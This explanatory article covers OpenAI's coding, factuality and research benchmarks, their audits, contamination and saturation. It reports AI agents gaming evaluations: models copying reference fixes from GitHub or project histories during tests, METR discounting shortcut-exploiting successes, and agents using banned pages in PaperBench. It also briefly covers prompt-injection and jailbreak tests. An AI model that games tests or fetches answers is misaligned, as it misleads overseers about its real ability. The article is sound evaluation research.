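# OpenAI's benchmarks and its reasons for replacing older tests, 2024 to 2026

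## What OpenAI said was wrong with existing tests

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and researchers use to compare models. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has built many, including five released between August 2024 and September 2025: SWE-bench Verified, on repairing software; MLE-bench, on building machine-learning systems; SimpleQA, on short factual questions; PaperBench, on reproducing published AI research; and GDPval, on the work of professionals such as lawyers and nurses. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, and then for SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a successor.

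For most of the five launches, OpenAI gave a reason other than models outgrowing the old tests.

### Saturation, contamination and validity

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its practical maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one of the safety reports the company publishes with its models, includes an example. A test called Connectors measures resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while it works. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1.000, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, GPT-5.4 scored 0.998, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000. Connectors therefore could not show whether Sol is harder to fool than GPT-5.5.

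A test's practical maximum can be well below a perfect score. On HealthBench, a 100-point test of answers to health questions, GPT-5 scored 57.7 after adjusting for answer length, and GPT-5.6 Sol, eleven months later, scored 57.0. OpenAI believes the test is nearing a "noise ceiling", a level at which quirks in the questions and grading hide real differences between models. Flat scores could also mean that the models had stopped improving at medicine, but over the same period scores on HealthBench Professional, a related test for clinicians' uses, rose from 46.2 to 60.5. OpenAI also found that gains on HealthBench Professional were much better than gains on HealthBench at predicting gains on its other internal tests.

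A test is contaminated when its tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. The students may not memorise everything, but they will do better than those who saw nothing in advance. Public tests are most at risk because developers train models on text from the public internet. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers, also uses "contamination" for cases where a model finds answers online during the test.

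Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test's makers say it measures. Contamination reduces validity by raising scores, while broken tasks reduce it by lowering them, since a good answer fails if the grader requires something the question never mentioned. A saturated test may still measure the right ability but fail to rank the best models. An example in the playbook gives a sense of how large these errors can be. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete, at a given level of reliability, tasks that take humans roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when reviewers discounted the successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

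### Why OpenAI needs tests

OpenAI needs tests partly for commercial reasons. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called it the best model for software engineering to date and quoted the trading firm Jane Street on how well it had done on the firm's own coding benchmarks. OpenAI also uses test results to choose what to research and to judge whether a model is safe to release. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* acknowledges that a flawed test can distort both decisions.

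OpenAI makes decisions about safety under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs. The April 2025 version tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. In each area OpenAI sets measurable thresholds, and it promises not to deploy a model that crosses them until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework defines two levels of capability, High for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for models that could open unprecedented ones.

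OpenAI describes its capability thresholds in words. High capability in self-improvement, for instance, means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, notes that the policy does not discuss the tests in detail. Scores alone therefore can't show that a model has reached a threshold. Someone has to make that judgment, and at OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) rates that model's reasoning version High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm.

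Still, test scores can affect decisions quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had concluded this the night before from expert assessments and a few days of internal test results. By the release on 3 September, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had encrypted the model's stored copies, begun monitoring all of the model's tool-using work and paused internal projects that did not yet comply. If the tests had understated the model's ability, OpenAI might have introduced those safeguards late or not at all.

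### The reasons at each launch

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because it was concerned that the original SWE-bench understated models' ability. The original, created by researchers outside OpenAI, asks a model to fix a real problem in real software, then checks whether the fix works by running hidden tests, which are programs the model cannot see. The best systems scored only 20%. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) attributes this partly to flaws in the tasks. Some descriptions left out what a solution needed, some hidden tests rejected correct solutions, and the software environment sometimes failed regardless of what the model did. In one task, a user had reported that a setting had no effect. The hidden test accepted only code that raised a warning with the exact wording the software's maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw.

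SWE-bench Verified keeps 500 tasks that human reviewers judged sound. OpenAI wanted it for the Preparedness Framework, an earlier version of which treated autonomous software engineering as a key component of "Medium" risk. OpenAI also admitted that the tasks had probably appeared in models' training data, a problem that removing bad tasks does not fix.

MLE-bench followed in October, with 75 contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) wrote in *MLE-bench* that language models already did impressively on many coding benchmarks, but few benchmarks measured whether an agent could do machine-learning engineering from start to finish by itself. They wanted to measure this skill because agents that had it could greatly accelerate science, and they offered the test as a measure of autonomy under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and similar policies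 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI called older tests saturated when it released SimpleQA on 30 October 2024. *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) names two of them, TriviaQA from 2017 and Natural Questions from 2019. It presents SimpleQA as more challenging, reporting that GPT-4o, then one of the company's leading models, scored under 40%, but it gives no scores on the older tests to support this. Difficulty was only one of four design aims, along with correct reference answers, a wide range of topics and ease of use. The larger purpose was to measure hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements, in a form simple enough to grade.

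In *PaperBench* (April 2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues focused less on the failings of older tests. They reasoned that agents able to reproduce AI research could speed up progress in the field, which called for careful study to keep AI development safe. They drew one narrow contrast with earlier work. Other researchers had already tested whether agents could use a paper's existing code, so PaperBench bars the original code and requires agents to write their own.

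OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which introduced GDPval that September, credits academic exams and coding contests with advancing models' reasoning but says they "often fall short" of what people do in their everyday work. OpenAI presented GDPval as the latest step in a progression that started with MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across dozens of subjects, and continued through SWE-bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench and then SWE-Lancer, which uses paid freelance software jobs.

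That progression is somewhat oversimplified. Chan and colleagues had presented MLE-bench, and Starace and colleagues PaperBench, as ways to monitor risky autonomy. A year or less later, OpenAI listed both as steps towards economic realism. It also described PaperBench as a test of "scientific reasoning and critique on research papers", although the task is to write and run code that reproduces a paper's results.

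### Three kinds of reason

OpenAI gave three reasons for replacing older tests: the test was faulty, models already scored near its maximum, or it measured the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified addressed the first problem, SimpleQA the second, and MLE-bench and GDPval the third. PaperBench fits the third category only loosely, because Starace and colleagues were mostly filling a gap.

Each reason for replacing a test leads to a different expectation about scores. If faulty tasks were holding models back, scores should rise once those tasks are removed. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, though part of that rise could come from an easier mix of tasks. If models had reached the ceiling on the old test, a useful replacement should bring scores down, as OpenAI intended with SimpleQA. If the old test measured the wrong thing, the old and new scores are not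 comparable, so a low score on MLE-bench is not evidence that models had reached the ceiling on the older coding tests.

Saturation explains only one launch in five. It explains SWE-bench Verified least well, because the best systems were still failing four in five tasks on the test it replaced. By February 2026, SWE-bench Verified itself looked closer to its ceiling, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI's stated reasons for dropping it were flawed hidden tests and contamination. Flawed tests and saturation overlap here, because tasks that no correct solution can pass lower the highest achievable score, so scores level off sooner.

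### Saturation in safety tests

OpenAI has been much more explicit about saturation in its safety tests. Its system cards report how models handle requests its policies disallow, such as those for hateful content or help with crime. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard set of such requests, and that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes. It planned to stop publishing those results and rely on a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, which it had introduced with its ChatGPT agent.

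OpenAI gave the same explanation in its 2026 system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it wrote that "our earlier Standard evaluations for these categories had become relatively saturated". OpenAI made no statement this direct about its own tests when it announced the five benchmarks.

The Production Benchmarks consist of conversations that resemble real use, many with several rounds of messages. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The harder cases restored room for improvement in some categories more than in others. GPT-5.5 avoided disallowed output in 82.2% of the harassment cases, 84.6% of the violence cases and 99.3% of the cases on nonviolent illicit behaviour. On extremism it scored 92.5%, while the three earlier models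 in the comparison all scored 100%. The harder test also had a fault of its own. GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than its predecessor on hate, but OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies permit.

Building a test from existing models' failures can also make later models look better, partly because their predecessors' mistakes determined what the test included. OpenAI acknowledged this effect in September 2026 for a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It wrote that older models' lower scores were to be expected because the attacks had targeted those models.

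Harder tests can also become saturated quickly. In the Astra card, OpenAI retired Connectors and a companion test of attacks through search and function calls because recent models had saturated both. It relied instead on attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose results it had first added to a system card on 3 August. A month later, Astra scored 99.79% against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which arrive through outside material, and 99.99% on tests in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI described the second result as saturated.

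## Coding tests graded by hidden programs: SWE-bench Verified and its audits

### How a SWE-bench task works

Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems with it. The set of code changes that fixed the issue, called a pull request, supplies both the reference solution, known as the gold patch, and the hidden tests.

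The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the fix. It edits the files through a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A grading program then runs two groups of hidden tests on the result. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. Those in the second pass both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the model broke something else. A solution counts only if it passes every test in both groups, and no person looks at the code.

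The scaffold can affect a score as much as the model does. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original test, rose from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one.

### How OpenAI made the Verified set

To find the sound tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers experienced in Python review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original benchmark. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the hidden tests were to fail a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure, or if it had another major flaw.

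This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and many for both. OpenAI picked 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many as possible that the developers expected to take more than an hour. There were only 45 of these, and 196 that they expected to take under 15 minutes.

The new set was therefore easier than the old one, where about 22% of tasks would take more than an hour. To check whether this explained why GPT-4o's score doubled, from 16% to 33.2%, OpenAI sorted tasks into bands of estimated difficulty and compared scores within each band. Scores rose within the bands. If the new set merely had more easy tasks, they would have stayed the same, as they appeared to do on SWE-bench Lite. This is good evidence for the easier bands, which had most of the tasks and showed the clearest effect, but weaker evidence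 for the rest, since there were only 45 hard tasks.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o solved the discarded tasks. If it solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that were kept, those account for about 10.5 of its original 16 percentage points. The other 5.5 points must have come from the discarded tasks, which implies that it solved about 8% of them. The discarded tasks were much harder to pass, but some were passable, and OpenAI itself said the filter was probably "overzealous".

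### The February 2026 audit

Eighteen months later OpenAI re-examined the tasks that models still failed. It ran o3, one of its reasoning models, 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

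Most of the faults were overly narrow tests, which OpenAI found in 35.5% of the audited problems. These tests require implementation details that a correct solution need not share. One task concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had asked for its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code that specify what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the request. A model could add the feature correctly, give its function another name, and fail because the tests can't import `get_annotation`.

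Another 18.8% had tests that were too broad, checking for features the description left out. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* exaggerated the result by reporting that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That percentage applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

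Models have since scored above the 84% ceiling. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for its model Claude Mythos Preview, and by June Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). Even if Mythos Preview solved all 418 of the other tasks, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 that OpenAI called "extremely difficult or impossible". Some of those 82 may never have been impossible, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 did not solve consistently, which includes problems it sometimes solved. A stronger model might also produce the name that a maintainer chose, either by guessing it or because it appeared in its training data.

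### Evidence of contamination

OpenAI first suspected its own models of having learned about the tasks in training, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The parameter appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

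OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had access to the gold patch and could vary its approach over up to 15 rounds, and a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced gold patches or exact wording from problem descriptions for some tasks.

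The examples OpenAI published show that all three models had seen some of the material in training, but not how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI didn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. Its conclusion that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark goes further than the evidence it published.

*BenchChecker* (2026), a study by outside researchers, reports that removing contaminated cases lowers the top ten submissions' scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8%. The relative drop is more than 20% on tasks rated at one to four hours and less than 10% on shorter ones. The paper's explanation is that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder.

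Anthropic reached a more reassuring conclusion about its own model, Mythos Preview. It had Claude compare each solution with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it. Anthropic then excluded the problems flagged at its main setting, which were 8% to 15% of each of three SWE-bench variants. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on the full Verified set, narrowed by no more than 3.5 points on any variant. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, though it also saw signs that the model had memorised some of the harder problems.

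Indirect signs of memorization can have other causes. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file to edit up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks from outside the benchmark. But reviewers had selected the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, as *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out, and a clear description also makes the right file easier to find. That paper finds many opportunities for contamination and fewer confirmed cases.

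### The move to SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, each with a list of requirements intended to fix the vagueness of raw GitHub issues. The reference solutions average 107.4 lines of code across 4.1 files. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 led at launch with 23.3%, when most top models scored over 70% on Verified. OpenAI also ran its contamination check on Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

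A day later, an outside auditor who had examined 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, with analysis by Claude, warned that Pro was "much, much worse" than Verified. The most common fault was that tests were so lenient they barely checked the feature, the opposite of the fault OpenAI had emphasised. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supplied an email address. Another task's tests wrongly required a filter for "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", because Pro's builders had copied the tests from a version of the software with a bug that its maintainers later fixed.

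Models could also find the answers to Pro during the test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, adopted Pro for its public dashboard and ran the models itself. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents searching the project's stored history for the later fix, or fetching the corrected code from the internet. CAIS blocked both routes. Some of its scores were lower than the developers' own, and others were higher. GPT-5.4 got 50.5% with CAIS's plain scaffold and 54.7% with OpenAI's, against a reported 57.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 56.7% against a reported 53.4%.

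In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from project histories. It replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve.

### The July 2026 retraction

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had run another audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task inside its software environment and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated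 that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

Some faults had also appeared in Verified, such as tests that were too strict and instructions that left out what the tests required. Other instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. The remaining category was low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

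### How a model can score 80.3% on a test that is 30% broken

Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on Pro, though the maximum would be roughly 70% if broken tasks were impossible to pass. It passed about 587 tasks, and the engineers' count leaves 482 sound ones, so at least 105 of its passes were on tasks they considered broken. On the agent-assisted count, the minimum is 56.

Low-coverage tests explain part of this. They account for about 69 tasks on the engineers' count and 30 on the other. Even if the model passed all of them, at least 36 passes remain to be explained on the engineers' count, or 26 on the other. In those cases, the model must have met a requirement that the instructions omitted or misstated, by inferring it from the surrounding code, by luck, from memory, or by finding the answer.

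Models can raise their scores substantially by looking up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The difference of 114 tasks is worth more than 15 percentage points on a 731-task test. Not every model looks up answers this often. When the same researchers left the network open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs.

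So readers cannot simply subtract OpenAI's 30% from 100 to get the highest possible score, or from a model's score to get its true ability. Lenient tests and copied answers offset some of the points lost to strict tests, by amounts that vary between models. Scores have kept rising since the retraction. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that collects published results, lists 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A model with that score must be passing about four in five of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers called broken.

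### What an audit of suspect tasks can miss

OpenAI chose the tasks for its February audit from those o3 had failed. This sampling is efficient at finding tests that reject correct solutions, but it tends to miss tests that accept incorrect ones, because a model passes those tasks. The 59.4% therefore cannot be extended to the other 362 tasks, and the 16.4% is best read as a minimum for the whole benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% errors. The group now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

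The July filter was broader because it could also flag lenient tests, but 445 tasks still never reached the engineers or the investigating agents. OpenAI does not report including a sample of unflagged tasks in the review, which would have shown how many faults the filter missed and how readily reviewers find fault with tasks they know were flagged. The outside audit was much smaller, but its 100 tasks were drawn at random, so its findings provide some evidence about the whole set.

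Dan and colleagues, of Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 tasks. They repaired 391 and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because on 223 of the repaired tasks they changed only grading files, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. A more telling figure is the 141 tasks, 19% of the set, whose tests required something the instructions never stated. For each repaired instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch had to write a solution that passed.

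Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks remaining in the repaired version, failing four. One of the repaired tasks asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. Its hidden test accepted only names without the ending ".app", which the instructions didn't mention, and no system in the researchers' earlier runs had solved it. Once they added the missing detail, all five systems they retested did. Faults in the test caused many of the failures on Pro that had looked like limits of the models, and with those faults repaired the benchmark is close to saturated. Memory may also have raised the scores, since the original fixes were public before these models existed, and blocking the network doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

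Finding lenient tests requires a different check, in which the auditor submits bad answers on purpose. *Veritas* (2026) applies this to DeepSWE, the test that Artificial Analysis had adopted in place of Pro. On 36 of 106 tasks, the grader gave full marks to the gold patch with one piece deleted. Some of the deleted pieces may not have mattered, but the result suggests that incomplete fixes can pass on DeepSWE too.

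### Whether dropping the tests suited OpenAI

The Decoder's February article raised a "possible strategic angle", that OpenAI might gain by retiring a contaminated benchmark because it can make rivals look better, especially the makers of open models. OpenAI did not single out competitors, since its evidence began with its own GPT-5.2 and implicated its own models alongside Anthropic's and Google's. But it left out the contamination rates for each model, which would be needed to determine who had benefited most.

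The timing of the July retraction adds to the suspicion. OpenAI published it the day before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the dates in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. GPT-5.6's launch results included a Pro score of 64.6%, nearly 16 points behind Anthropic's best. OpenAI also had reason to favor the alternatives. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index, The Decoder reported, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

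A motive does not make the findings wrong, however, and Scale AI's researchers confirmed them despite the company's interest in defending its own benchmark. They changed or discarded two thirds of the tasks. OpenAI's models also do not lead on the corrected version, where Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.5%.

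## Tests with an answer key, a human leaderboard or a rubric: SimpleQA, MLE-bench and PaperBench

Hidden tests suit software repair because a program can check whether code works. OpenAI needed other ways to grade facts, predictions and research. SimpleQA compares answers with an answer key, MLE-bench ranks an agent's work against past human contestants, and PaperBench uses a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.

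### SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the question writers saw four OpenAI models' answers to each draft question and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4.

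That filter was bound to lower the scores of GPT-4 and closely related models. The researchers also tested Anthropic's models to see whether the questions were hard for other models too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the questions weren't hard only for OpenAI's models.

A second person independently answered every SimpleQA question, and OpenAI dropped those where the answer disagreed with the question writer's. A third person then answered a random 1,000 of the remaining questions and matched the answer key on 94.4%. The researchers examined the mismatches and found real faults in 28 questions, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradicted each other. They estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

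In SimpleQA, a ChatGPT model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a question asks for a footballer, for example, an answer that hedges by naming both the right player and a wrong one counts as incorrect. The researchers read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

The combined score, called the F-score, is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions the model got right, and the share it got right among those it attempted. For a model that attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *c* right, this simplifies to 2*c* / (*n* + *a*). Suppose three models take a 100-question test:

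| Approach | Attempted | Right | Wrong | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at everything | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% | −40 |
| Answers only when confident | 25 | 20 | 5 | 32% | +15 |
| Answers when confident, then guesses the rest | 100 | 35 | 65 | 35% | −30 |

The cautious model scores higher than the one that always guesses, as OpenAI intended. But it could score higher still by guessing at the other 75 questions, even if only one guess in five is right. A guess raises the F-score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score, a threshold of 16% for the cautious model. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the F-score can encourage guessing. Subtracting points for wrong answers avoids the problem, but someone has to decide how many to subtract.

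In the launch results, two models with similar F-scores differed widely in how often they gave wrong answers. GPT-4o scored 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0, but GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions and got 60.8% wrong, while Claude declined 35% and got 36.1% wrong. Someone worried about false statements would have preferred Claude despite its lower F-score. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest F-score at launch, 44.8.

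### Web search, corrected answers and longer replies

SimpleQA scores with and without web search are not comparable. The question writers took their answers from web pages, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. A model with a search tool can find the same pages, so its score mostly reflects how well it searches and reads. The third person also looked things up and scored 94.4%, which gives a rough idea of what search makes possible.

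Google researchers have since corrected the test. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report wrong answers in the key, an uneven spread of topics and redundant questions. Their 1,000-question version focuses on what a model knows without looking anything up. Almost a year after SimpleQA's launch, the best model on it was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ahead of GPT-5 but with an F-score of only 55.6. Google made both the revised test and the winning model, but it released the questions and grading code, so others can check the result.

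An answer key works only for questions with one short answer. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on such questions also write accurate long replies. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) give reason to doubt it in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They asked 16 models the same factual questions both alone and as part of a longer request, and the answers systematically differed. For example, a model could give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in an account of his life. Models also tended to make further errors after making one.

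OpenAI used SimpleQA as a hallucination test in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, where it reported accuracy and the hallucination rate separately. The only test in the hallucination section of the GPT-5.6 system card measures how the model performs in cases that users had flagged.

### MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests whether an agent can build machine-learning systems by entering it in 75 past Kaggle contests. In a typical contest, the agent receives a description and a dataset, trains a model and submits a file of predictions. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed contests, excluded community contests, which are vetted less rigorously, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. Kaggle often keeps test data private, so in those cases they made a new test set, usually from 10% of the public training data.

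A grading program scores the predictions and works out where they would have placed on the contest's final leaderboard. Kaggle's rules then determine the medal. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% if at least 1,000 teams entered, the top 100 if 250 to 999 entered, and the top 40% if fewer did. The headline score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. A score of 100% would be exceptional, since only nine people had won medals in as many Kaggle contests as the benchmark includes.

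At launch, o1-preview had the highest score, 16.9%. It used AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle contests, and had 24 hours and one graphics processor for each attempt. It averaged seven gold medals, while a person needs five to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster. This is only a loose comparison, because the human contestants often had weeks or months, but many of them competed before newer machine-learning techniques existed, and the agent's test data was not quite the same as theirs.

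As on SWE-bench, the scaffold made a large difference. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenHands and 0.8% with another called MLAB. With the two general scaffolds, the agent often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting it to improve its work. In 2026, *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* still found dramatic differences between scaffolds running the same model.

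Repeated attempts also raised the score. With eight tries at each contest, o1-preview doubled its medal rate to 34.1%, and GPT-4o needed six tries to match o1-preview's result from one. These figures count a contest as a success if any attempt wins a medal. Someone using the agent for real work would have to pick the best attempt without seeing the hidden test data, so the practical benefit is probably smaller. Extra time helped less, with GPT-4o rising from 8.7% to 11.8% when its limit went from 24 to 100 hours. A second graphics processor made no clear difference, and the researchers saw no sign in the logs they read that GPT-4o had tried to use it.

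Because the contests and many winning solutions are public, Chan and colleagues also checked for contamination. When they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests harder to recognise, GPT-4o's medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. GPT-4o also did no better on contests whose web pages were more familiar to its base model. This is good evidence that contamination did little to raise GPT-4o's score, but later models may have learned more from the public solutions.

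A leaderboard scores agents only on their results. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of such tests, notes that this lets them solve problems in ways people would not. But a leaderboard requires a task with a single number to maximise. Kaggle supplies a clear problem, tidy data and a measure of success, while AI researchers often have to come up with all three themselves. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduces a competing test, adds that MLE-bench's emphasis on managing data and formatting submissions may draw attention away from understanding machine learning.

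### PaperBench

PaperBench is closer to research. An agent receives one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and must reproduce its results without the original authors' code. It can browse the web, except for banned pages. Starace and colleagues found that ten of 646 runs had used banned pages, and gave those runs zero. When the agent finishes, the graders run its code on a fresh machine, which helps them tell reproduced results from numbers the agent typed in.

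OpenAI wrote each paper's rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. The rubric, which the agent never sees, is a tree that divides the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in criteria that a submission either meets or fails. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these criteria in total. Some concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's.

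Every item has a weight, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it. For example, a paper might have a main experiment with weight 3 and a secondary one with weight 1. The main experiment's criteria are correct code (weight 1), a completed run (weight 1) and matching results (weight 2). An agent that meets the first two but gets different results scores 50% on that branch. If it also fully reproduces the secondary experiment, its total is (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4, or 62.5%.

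Partial credit lets PaperBench measure progress long before any agent can reproduce a whole paper, but an agent could score 62.5% without reproducing the paper's main finding. Readers who want to know whether an agent can replicate research need to see its scores on the results criteria separately.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led at launch with 21.0%, and o1 came second with 13.2%. No other model reached 10%. Most of the models often quit early, either claiming to have finished or saying they had hit a problem they could not solve. A second scaffold, which removed the option to stop and encouraged step-by-step work, reversed the top two by raising o1 to 24.4% and lowering Claude to 16.1%.

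### The AI judge and the human researchers

Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge. For each criterion, the judge reads the paper, the rubric and the ten files that look most relevant. To check the judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers themselves. It agreed with them on 83% of criteria, compared with 48% for random marking. The larger o1 reached 84% but cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini.

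The judge gets about one criterion in six wrong. If these errors are random, they matter less because they partly cancel out over hundreds of criteria. They would not cancel out if the judge were consistently too generous to code that merely looks right. The researchers called for tests with submissions designed to fool the judge.

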